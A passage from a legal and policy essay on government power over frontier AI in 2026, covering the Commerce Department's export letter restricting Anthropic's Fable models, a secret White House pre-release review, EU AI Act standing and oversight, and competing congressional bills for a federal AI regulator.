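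Lutnick's letter went beyond those countries to cover every foreign person, whatever their purpose, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The government could argue that a narrower ban would fail because a Chinese intelligence officer can easily open an account through a third country. That is a fair reason to control access widely, but a poor reason to exclude Anthropic's own foreign researchers, some of whom the company might have needed to fix the problem.

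#### Is a model "technology"?

The act defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use another item, while the regulations use the word "required". Model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the part of a model that fits this definition most easily, because anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. In January 2025, under Biden, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced models to the control list. Four months later, under Trump, BIS announced it would not enforce the rule.

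Lutnick's letter went further and treated the models themselves as controlled, but it did not identify the item they were necessary for. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but Mayer Brown notes that the word has been there since at least 1996, so its drafters could not have had Fable in mind.

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggests a better theory for the government, under which a particular answer could count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop controlled hacking software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter restricted two whole models, not a category of answers. Most answers have nothing to do with hacking, so the theory could justify a total ban only if Anthropic could not filter out the dangerous ones. The two sides dispute whether it could.

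The regulations also exempt published software, and according to the Harvard essay, Anthropic could plausibly rely on this exemption. That argument seems weak, since the company had given the public access to Fable but had never published the model.

#### Is remote use an "export"?

The government's hardest problem is that Fable's weights never leave Anthropic's servers. A user sends a question to those servers and gets an answer back.

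BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated this kind of remote access as outside export control. A company could let foreigners use software on an American server if they could not download it and received no code or controlled technology. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, and the software industry had relied on them for years.

Similarly, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But BIS explained in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release.

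The government's best reply is that foreign laboratories could use distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger model's answers. A laboratory that sends millions of questions could copy some of the model's abilities without seeing its weights, and Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers do this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Experts can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may be much easier. Even so, the risk would justify limits on customers who send suspicious numbers of questions, but not a ban on foreign customers who send only a few.

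The House of Representatives also seems to have thought that Commerce lacked this power. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. The bill was still pending when Lutnick sent the letter. Administration lawyers could argue that the bill would only confirm an existing power, and an unfinished bill is weak evidence of what an older law means. The bill is more persuasive alongside three official opinions that support the same conclusion.

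The letter's legal support therefore depends heavily on who wanted to use the models:

| Person | Was access an export? | Was there a military-intelligence risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign employee of Anthropic who handles the weights | Probably, as a deemed export | Only with evidence about that person |
| Officer of a Chinese intelligence service using the model online | Doubtful | Yes |
| Company employee in Canada using the model online | Doubtful | Hardly |
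| Foreign student in the United States using the model online | Doubtful | Hardly |

No row of the table has a clearly favorable answer for the government in both columns. BIS may change its interpretation, but after *Loper Bright* judges need not defer to it, and they would have good reason to prefer the older one. Three days after the letter, Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". That seems right for weights and perhaps for some dangerous answers, but the order as Lutnick wrote it probably went beyond the law.

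The 1977 emergency powers law would not have been an easy substitute. It can cover services as well as goods, and the Treasury has used it to stop Americans from supplying some cloud services to Russia. But it forbids the president to restrict "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers.

#### A different approach in November

Commerce addressed remote access again in a chip rule that took effect on 19 November. The rule requires an exporter to get a licence for advanced AI chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. That is the combined performance of roughly 760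 Nvidia H100 chips.

The rule controls a physical chip based on how it is later used, so Commerce does not have to claim that remote use is itself an export. The law firm Wiley concludes in its alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the bureau's old position without fully overturning it.

The same rule formally removed the entry for model weights from the control list. Commerce could create a new entry with published technical criteria, so developers would know in advance which models need a licence. Until it does, the obvious way to restrict a model quickly is to send another letter.

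### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, so the only known court challenge came from one of its customers. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada, had a contract to use Fable 5 and had built its platform on it. On 23 June, Legion asked a federal court in Washington to annul the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It argues that the order goes beyond the 2018 act and that Fable 5's answers are informational materials.

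Commerce lifted the restrictions a week later. There seems to be no public report of a ruling or dismissal by early December. The government can argue that the court has nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that Lutnick expressly kept the option of changing the requirements, and that federal courts may still decide a case when the defendant has stopped the conduct but could resume it. Legion would also have to overcome Congress's limits on court review of export decisions.

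HSF Kramer concludes that cooperating with the government may work better for a developer than going to court. That is sensible advice for a company losing customers every day. But if every developer follows it, no court will decide whether Commerce can control the use of a model.

### The unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 gave officials until 1 August to write the details of the voluntary review, and they met the deadline. On 4 August they went over the framework with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The White House did not plan to publish the framework and would give the details only to participating companies (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

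There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret. If it were published, attackers could learn which abilities worry the NSA most, and developers could train their models to pass it without making them safer. But these risks do not explain why the procedure, the time limits and the choice of trusted partners are also secret. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders cannot learn which companies the framework covers or how officials reach their decisions.

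Secrecy also affects competition. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that smaller laboratories complained Washington might be deciding who gets a head start. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview largely left out open-source developers. A company that does not know the rules cannot easily decide whether to join or how to design a model that will pass.

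The administration also told CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to pause its public reports on models while officials implement the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* attributes this to unnamed sources cited by The Wall Street Journal.

On 30 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) announced a separate "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies promised internal controls, independent audits and a board-level committee to review progress. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism for enforcing it (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

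The August framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The White House does not appear to have published it since.

### A licence in all but name?

In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, Adam Conner argues that the review is voluntary "in name only". Under an ordinary licensing law, the government sets standards, decides who may have a product and approves its sale. Conner says the administration did all of this between June and August without a statute. It took Anthropic's models off the market, chose who could use them first and cleared GPT-5.6 for release. Developers now know that if they refuse a government request, their models may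 be taken off the market too.

Conner objects that a president can use such a power in secret and without rules. An administration could, for example, give one political party early access to a model before an election, or delay a release until the developer changed the model's output about politics. Conner does not object to the government having the power, and accepts that the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but wants Congress to authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

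The main objection is that developers can still legally release a model without anyone's permission. Commerce withdrew its order after 18 days, and OpenAI agreed to a delay of less than two weeks. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system. Two cases in one month are also a small sample, and the September commitment suggests that Trump still prefers self-regulation.

Still, "de facto" seems a fair description of what happened in June and July. OpenAI had a finished product and wanted to sell it to everyone, but waited until officials agreed. It is much less clear whether the practice has continued, because the administration has published neither the framework nor a list of the models it has reviewed.

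Heath is more worried about a partnership between the White House and the largest developers. In Heath's account, the administration governs by controlling chokepoints, the places in an economic network that others cannot avoid. It can then reward allies, punish opponents and set rules without legislation. Leading developers may welcome this, since trusted partners get early access to the best models while competitors have to wait.

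Heath wrote before the 12 June letter, and later events support only part of the argument. Large companies saw the framework first, while smaller ones had to guess what it contained. But the administration can evidently use a chokepoint against its partners too. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, was the first to suffer, and Altman was openly unhappy about the delay to GPT-5.6.

Some developers had asked for more government involvement. Altman endorsed the executive order when Trump signed it. Two days before the letter, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that the testers found unacceptably dangerous, with protection against political favouritism. The letter differed from his proposal because it imposed a block without publishing a test.

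Free-market critics would have preferred no block at all. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that all software has weaknesses that need fixing, and that finding one is not a national security crisis. If the government can withdraw a model whenever someone reports a flaw, developers have less reason to invest in new models, and competitors have a reason to report flaws. This is a good argument against using export law for routine defects, but it is less convincing for a model that could do serious damage before its developer fixed the flaw.

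### Dependence on decisions in Washington

Customers outside the United States lost Fable without warning or a way to appeal. Their governments had found nothing wrong with the model, and most customers had no connection to a country that worried Commerce. Lutnick's letter removed two models from every market at once, whereas a recall by a European regulator removes a model only from the European market.

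The shutdown also hurt people who defend computer networks. Axios reported that it weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies. CEPA, a Washington think tank on transatlantic relations, argues that the decision angered Europeans and helped Chinese competitors. Lutnick's first exemptions went to organisations in the United States, so allied defenders had to wait longer than American ones.

The licence requirement applied to foreign regulators as well as foreign customers. Anthropic would have needed an American licence before an official of the EU's AI Office could test Fable in June. The Office has since gained the power to demand access, so if Commerce sent a similar letter now, a developer could face an EU demand for access and an American ban on granting it. The developer would then have to break one of the two laws unless Commerce issued a licence or the Commission withdrew its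 demand.

Between 26 and 30 June, the newest models from both Anthropic and OpenAI were available only to users the US government had approved, so buying from several American developers would not have avoided the restrictions. The EU's rule that some SAFE-funded weapons must not depend on parts under another country's control looks more sensible as a result.

Two days after the letter, Kohli (2026) argued in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* that India needs sovereign AI, meaning models and computing that a country controls itself. A government that runs an open model on its own machines can keep using it whatever the US government decides, although the model may be weaker.

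The hardware is harder to replace. Europe's largest public supercomputer runs on Nvidia chips, and so would most new data centres for advanced AI. The November rule added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for certain buyers headquartered in the United States. A country that builds its own model to avoid US export controls on models may therefore still need a US licence to buy the chips.

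## Who holds each power at the end of 2026, and who can check it

At the end of 2026, the European Commission and the US Commerce Department have the strongest powers over frontier AI because each can cut off access to a model. Most other public bodies can only set terms for companies that want their funding or business.

| Power | Holder | Legal basis | Who must be consulted | Are decisions public? | Who can sue |
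|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model supervision (EU) | Commission, through the AI Office | AI Act (Articles 114 and 16 TFEU) | The AI Board of national representatives, before an evaluation | A list of systemic-risk models, but not usually requests to developers | The developer, member states, EU institutions |
| Funding terms (EU) | Commission, with national committees | Mainly Articles 173 and 182 to 188 TFEU | The committee, whose approval the Defence Fund requires | Work programmes, but not the ethics experts' names | Rejected applicants, member states, EU institutions |
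| Funding terms (US) | Commerce Department, for broadband grants | 2021 broadband law | No clear duty | Grant terms | States, on narrow grounds |
| Purchasing (EU) | Mostly national and local bodies | Laws under the single-market powers | Usually nobody | Large contracts, except secret ones | Rival bidders, in national courts |
| Purchasing (US) | Each agency | Procurement statutes | For a supply-chain designation, the agency's own senior officials | Most contract awards, but not always the evidence for a designation | Bidders, designated companies |
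| Emergency lending (EU) | Council, on a Commission proposal | Article 122 TFEU | No duty to consult Parliament | Loan decisions, but not all spending plans | Member states, Parliament |
| Export licences (EU) | National governments | EU trade power (Article 207 TFEU) and national law | Other governments, in some cases | Mostly totals | The exporter, in national courts |
| Export licences (US) | Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Other departments, for ordinary applications | Regulations, but not letters or licences | The exporter, on narrow grounds |
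| Review before release (US) | NSA and White House | Executive Order 14409, no statute | Nobody outside government | No | Probably nobody |

The EU has no procedure for approving models before release, and the United States has no federal agency with general supervision of models on sale. The US government does not seem to have used emergency loans to set terms for frontier developers.

### Who can sue in the EU

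A developer that the AI Office fines can easily challenge the fine in court. Article 263 TFEU gives the addressee of a decision two months to challenge it, and under the AI Act the judges can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. It is much harder for the developer's customers to challenge the decision.

Anyone other than an act's addressee must normally show "direct and individual concern" to challenge it. *The key is in the door*, a commentary on a recent standing case, explains that direct concern means the act itself changes the person's legal position and leaves no real discretion to whoever carries it out. Individual concern means the applicant stands out from everyone else the act might affect, for instance by belonging to a closed group. The Court of Justice set this test in 1963, when it rejected a challenge by Plaumann, a German clementine importer, to the Commission's refusal to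 let Germany lower the duty on clementines. The refusal hurt Plaumann but did not single it out, because anyone could start importing clementines.

A hospital in Lisbon that lost its diagnostic software because the Commission had the underlying model withdrawn would probably fail both tests. The withdrawal would change the developer's legal duties but arguably not the hospital's, and thousands of other users would be in the same position.

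The treaty makes it easier to challenge general rules that are not legislation. If such a rule takes effect without further implementing measures, an applicant only has to show that the rule directly concerns it. If the Commission lowered the AI Act's computing threshold, a developer newly above it might be able to challenge the change on this basis.

People who cannot challenge an EU act directly have to go through a national court, which can ask the Court of Justice whether the act is valid, but only as part of a live national dispute. The AI Office deals with developers directly, so as its role grows, national authorities make fewer decisions that anyone could contest.

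A case about Polish judges could make it easier for private parties to bring challenges in the EU courts. In 2022 four associations of judges challenged the Council's approval of Poland's plan for spending EU recovery money, partly because they thought its conditions on judicial independence were too weak. The General Court, which hears private challenges first, dismissed the case in 2024 for lack of standing. On 16 April 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta advised the Court of Justice to overturn that ruling in the appeal, *Medel* (C-555/24 P).

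Ćapeta distinguishes associations that represent their members' combined interests from those that exist to defend an interest of society. An association of the second kind could sue in its own name if an EU act directly affected that interest and if its core purpose set it apart from other associations. The judges' associations meet this test because they exist to defend judicial independence. By the same reasoning, a group devoted to human control of weapons might be able to challenge a funding decision on military AI, while a general digital rights group might not.

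The opinion does not bind the judges, and it is less radical than it sounds. Ćapeta accepts that only a treaty change could remove the requirement of direct and individual concern. She also rejects the argument that a chilling effect on other judges, or extra work for them, amounts to direct concern. Guillermo Íñiguez, whom the commentary cites, objects that the line between reinterpreting the standing rules and changing them is less clear than the Court has traditionally admitted. The new test could also help industry, because a trade association might describe innovation as an interest of society.

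### Foreign policy and the courts

The Court has almost no jurisdiction over the EU's foreign and security policy, but it can review sanctions on individuals and check whether a measure belongs under that policy. In 2024 it let relatives of people killed or missing in Kosovo pursue part of a damages claim against an EU mission, because that part did not concern political or strategic choices.

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg could fill some of this gap if the EU joined the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice blocked an earlier attempt to join, partly because the Strasbourg court would have reviewed foreign-policy acts that the EU's own judges could not. The Court of Justice scheduled a hearing on a revised agreement for 7 and 8 December 2026. *Why the Court of Justice Should Say No Again to EU Accession* (Butler 2026) argues that the Court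 should reject this agreement too, because the treaties have not changed.

For now, this gap has a limited effect on frontier AI. The AI Act, the European Defence Fund and the EU's SAFE loans all rest on economic powers, so the Court can review them. European armies mostly buy and use AI under national law, and people can already bring cases against their governments in Strasbourg. The gap would become serious if the EU ran missions that relied on AI to choose whom to watch or attack.

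### Rules that Parliament can only reject

Parliament can block a Commission delegated act, such as a new computing threshold, if at least 361 of its 720 members vote to object, but it cannot amend the act. Either Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts. The AI Act grants that power for five years from August 2024 and extends it automatically for another five unless Parliament or the Council objects in time.

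Parliament has less control over implementing acts. It can tell the Commission that a draft exceeds the powers granted by the law in question. The Commission must then reconsider the draft, but may adopt it unchanged.

The proposed European Competitiveness Fund would also weaken the member states' control. At present, the Commission needs a positive vote from a committee of member-state representatives to adopt work programmes under the Defence Fund and several similar programmes, and in many others a committee can block it. According to *Consolidating Commission Executive Power Through the European Competitiveness Fund?*, most parts of the new fund, including digital technology, would instead use an advisory procedure, in which the Commission must consider the committee's opinion but can go ahead anyway. Committees would keep a blocking vote over most defence, security and space matters.

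Work programmes contain the eligibility and award criteria. If one were not in place by 1 October of the preceding year, the Commission could adopt it at once under an urgency procedure, for up to six months. The Commission could also use a delegated act to change a €70 billion investment guarantee by up to 20%, or €14 billion.

Parliament votes each year on whether to approve the Commission's spending, but only after the money is spent. The article calls this vote non-binding and finds that audit reports rarely lead to sanctions. The threat of refusing approval still has some political weight, but it is a poor way to correct a single AI grant.

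### Explaining decisions to the public

A dispute over Hungary's EU funds could strengthen citizens' claim to an explanation. In December 2023 the Commission decided that Hungary had met its conditions on judicial independence, which made about €10.2 billion available. It did not publish the decision. Parliament sued, and in February 2026 Advocate General Ćapeta proposed that the Court of Justice of the European Union annul the decision (*Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-225/24*, 2026).

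Ćapeta found that the Commission had released the money before the required reforms were in force or being applied, without explaining why. She argues that once the Commission sets conditions, it must show that the recipient has met each one. It owes that explanation to all EU citizens as well as to Hungary, because public money is at stake.

If the judges adopt this view, it could apply to military AI. The Commission would find it harder to approve a Defence Fund grant for a drone with autonomous functions without explaining how the project satisfies the rule on human control. But the opinion relies partly on the earlier suspension of Hungary's money, and a court might demand less explanation for a grant that had not been suspended. An explanation kept in a confidential file would also do little to help citizens.

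People who lack standing can still ask for the Commission's documents and sue if it refuses, although exceptions protect security, investigations and trade secrets. They can also complain to the European Ombudsman, whose findings are not binding.

### Challenging an export order in the United States

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 normally requires most federal agencies to consult the public before they issue a regulation, and lets people harmed by a decision challenge it in court as arbitrary. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export controls from both provisions. Commerce must still offer a formal hearing before it imposes a civil penalty, but a company can get that hearing only after Commerce has accused it of breaking the rules.

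A company can still argue that Commerce has exceeded its authority under the 2018 act, but the standard is hard to meet. In 2020 Commerce put part of the Hong Kong textile group Esquel on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour in Xinjiang. Esquel argued that Congress had not authorised such listings to protect human rights. In 2022 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing because Esquel had to show that Commerce had clearly violated the statute, not just offer a better reading of an ambiguous text. The Supreme Court was similarly strict in a 2025 case about nuclear waste, saying that such claims rarely succeed.

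That would make a letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 difficult to overturn, even if Commerce misread the law. The 2018 act does not specifically forbid Commerce from treating remote use of a model as an export. *Loper Bright*, which requires judges to find a statute's best reading, is also less help to a challenger because it rests on the Administrative Procedure Act, which does not apply to export controls.

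Constitutional claims are more promising. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a US Navy site in Oregon. Although the statute barred courts from reviewing that order, the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2014 that Ralls should have had access to the unclassified evidence and a chance to answer it. A developer that got 90 minutes' notice could make the same argument. If it won, it would get a fairer procedure, but it might not get its model back.

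A developer could also argue that officials punished it for its opinions, which would violate the First Amendment. The argument depends on evidence of motive, and judges can interpret the same events differently. In Anthropic's two cases against the Defense Department, one court found retaliation and the other did not.

A company that defied an order and raised these arguments as a defence would probably get fuller review, since judges interpret criminal statutes for themselves. But few executives would take that risk, because a wilful export violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

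Anthropic sued the Defense Department but never sued Commerce over the June letter. It had already lost its relationship with the Defense Department, whereas Commerce could restore Anthropic's two best models at any time. A frontier developer may also need Commerce's permission for later models and for chips in foreign data centres. An official can retaliate by processing applications slowly, and the developer would have trouble proving the motive.

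### What Congress can find out

The 2018 act keeps licence applications and related information from the public unless the commerce secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Congress can still get them if the chair or the senior minority member of a responsible committee asks, so the party out of power already had a way to examine the June restrictions.

This check should become stronger in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), advice to companies from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts subpoenas and hearings on chip exports, the armed forces' use of AI and their relationships with developers. The firm also expects questions about companies' financial ties to the administration, including donations to the White House ballroom project. It expects Congress to ask whether staffing changes have affected the independence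 of the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which has been renamed again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick is due before the Senate Banking Committee on 17 December, mainly because of a scandal over Nvidia chips reaching China. Hearings can embarrass a secretary and bring out documents, but they cannot lift a restriction. An 18-day restriction on a company's model will also end long before a committee gets a reply.

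### Where nobody has to answer

Requests are the easiest way for officials to avoid court review. EU courts can annul only acts with binding legal effects, and American courts usually require a final decision. When OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the administration's request, it was unclear whether there was a decision to challenge.

The White House has also agreed deadlines with the six companies behind September's safety commitments, through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls by the end of January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). These promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

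One of the task force's vice chairs is Emil Michael, the defence official who wrote the memorandum against Anthropic during their contract dispute. Anthropic may well want an outside auditor, but any company would take a risk by refusing this group.

The First Amendment offers some protection against government requests that are really threats. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled for the National Rifle Association, which accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views. But in another 2024 case the Court turned away social media users who blamed the government for the removal of their posts, since they could not show that the platforms would have acted differently without official pressure. OpenAI's customers would face the same difficulty in challenging a model's delay.

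Another weakness is that judges test an indirect power against the aim its holder cites. The Court of Justice would therefore ask whether the AI Act helps the single market, not whether the AI Office is a suitable body to guard against loss of control. EU law prohibits "misuse of powers", or using a power mainly for an undeclared purpose, but this is hard to prove. Even in the Hungarian case, where Ćapeta accepted much of Parliament's argument, she found the misuse claim insufficiently substantiated.

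US courts can block an agency's action when the agency gives a false reason for it. In 2019 the Supreme Court blocked a citizenship question on the census because the Commerce Department's explanation seemed contrived. But the Court was applying the Administrative Procedure Act, and export controls are exempt from it. If Commerce gave a contrived reason for using export controls to remove a model from the world market, courts could not block the decision under that act.

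The division between civilian and military uses makes it harder to see a model's risks as a whole. The AI Office can examine the version on general sale, a defence ministry tests whatever it buys, and the NSA studies cyber capabilities, but none of them has to assess all the uses together. The American task force could do so because intelligence and defence officials help lead it, but it works through voluntary promises and has few formal duties to explain itself.

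Many of the people these decisions affect have no case to bring. Foreign companies operating abroad generally cannot rely on the First Amendment, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2020 in a case about foreign aid groups. A Canadian firm that loses access to a model would have to argue that Commerce exceeded its statute, which is difficult. Someone injured by a badly tested weapon would have even less chance of contesting the grant that paid for it.

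### Faster than a legislature

The best defence of indirect authority is that legislatures are slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by 17 September. The AI Act took more than five years to go from proposal to enforceable rules for frontier models, while Commerce restricted Fable 5 within days of its release.

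Indirect measures are also easier to undo than statutes, which can last for decades even when they are bad. Commerce withdrew its June order after 18 days. Without indirect measures, some risks might have faced no public control.

But the need for speed justifies keeping the procedure for Executive Order 14409's review secret only for the first weeks. Officials have had since August to publish it, and an emergency in June does not justify keeping it secret in December.

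Indirect powers can also provide less control than they seem to. The June letter restricted only foreigners' access, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could legally have kept using Fable. If developers build better identity checks, the next letter may leave a dangerous model open to most people in the United States.

Some critics fear that improvised controls will become permanent. The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (2026) describes the voluntary review as fast and flexible but without a legal penalty for companies that ignore it. The essay raises the question of whether such arrangements will lead to statutes or substitute for them. So far they seem to have encouraged legislation. Within six months of the June letter, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills, one of which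 would make the administration's informal approvals a legal requirement.

Indirect authority is therefore defensible as a temporary measure when a model may do serious harm before a legislature can act. It is a poor basis for permanent supervision, because officials who have months to prepare can also explain their rules and let someone challenge them.

### Three bills for a federal regulator

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act is unrelated to the EU's SAFE loans.

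| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Rep. Don Beyer and two colleagues |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| Main control | Power to block, but no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Binding standards and power to block |
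| Status in early December 2026 | Revised bill | New bill | Discussion draft, with one Republican backer |

Any of them would improve accountability by creating formal decisions. A developer could challenge a refusal in court, and the Administrative Procedure Act would apply unless Congress wrote another exemption. Judges could then ask whether the evidence supported the refusal, which they cannot do with an export letter. The regulator would also be judging safety openly, instead of having to justify its decisions as export controls.

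The MONITOR Act would be the most direct replacement for the present system. Its weakness is that licensing would let the administration decide on every advanced model, and the regulator would sit in the department that sent the June letter. Court review would limit political favouritism but not remove it, especially if officials only had to delay a rival's approval.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act dealt with this partly by letting state attorneys general receive safety reports and enforce the law themselves, so a president could not end enforcement by telling federal officials to stop (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Penalties ran up to $1 million per violation per day. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) counted a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion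 in damage. Trahan has since revised the bill.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. For American developers, this would settle the question about unreleased models that the EU has left open. The regulator could limit how fast capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so injured people would gain a claim against the company, but not against the regulator.

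Direct government testing seems the better choice while so few companies build frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on another policy blueprint, counts roughly five and suggests that, at that scale, government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a private testing industry from scratch. It also warns that a testing requirement for government purchases is only as effective as the testing centre's capacity allows. The SAFE AI Act would face the same limit, because it would need enough evaluators to keep up with every release.

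Most of that bill's measures would start only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once. The administration would presumably keep using its present powers in the meantime. Commerce would also keep its export powers afterwards unless Congress abolished them, so a president who disliked the new procedure could still act by letter under those powers.

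An express law can reduce public control. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers would arguably have made it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today. In July, Bullock considered the Great American AI Act the best federal framework so far, but concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that it would do more harm than good as written, because it would override so many state laws. The three newer proposals avoid that trade-off, but any of them would need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses.

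### Time limits, publication and a treaty article

Expiry dates would be a simpler reform. An is-informed letter could lapse after 30 days unless Commerce renewed it with written reasons. That limit would not have helped Fable's users in June, since the restrictions ended sooner. It would prevent an emergency measure from becoming permanent through neglect, as long as renewal took real effort. The AI Act's self-renewing delegation is a bad model because it continues if nobody acts.

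Time limits can also prevent judicial review, because a court may decide that an expired order leaves it nothing to rule on. American courts make an exception for short-lived disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties. Congress could go further and let them rule on any expired export letter, so that a developer could still challenge the letter's legality after getting its models back.

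Government disclosure would help people who cannot sue. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a consensus is emerging that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Governments have not accepted the same duty. The White House could publish everything about its review except the NSA's benchmarks. It could release the names of the models it has examined after a delay. The July FRONTIER Act let developers remove trade secrets and security details from their reports, and Commerce could publish its letters with the same kinds of information removed.

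In Europe, the most ambitious remedy is to add an express mandate for AI to the treaties. Governments would have to decide whether the EU should govern the technology, and judges could assess safety rules against a safety aim. All 27 member states would have to ratify the change, some perhaps after a referendum. The existing alternative is the residual power in Article 352 TFEU, which requires unanimity in the Council and Parliament's consent, and cannot serve foreign and security policy aims.

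An express mandate could also leave the EU with less power than it has now. Governments would probably insist on excluding national security and perhaps research, and the minimum wage judgment suggests that the Court would enforce at least the core of those exclusions.

Amending the AI Act would be much easier. Parliament and the Council could state whether a developer's duties begin during training or only when it offers a model for sale, and explain how starting during training would help the single market. The amendment would still have an indirect legal basis, and the Court might still reject it. But elected politicians would settle the question in public rather than leave it to the AI Office and the first developer it fines.
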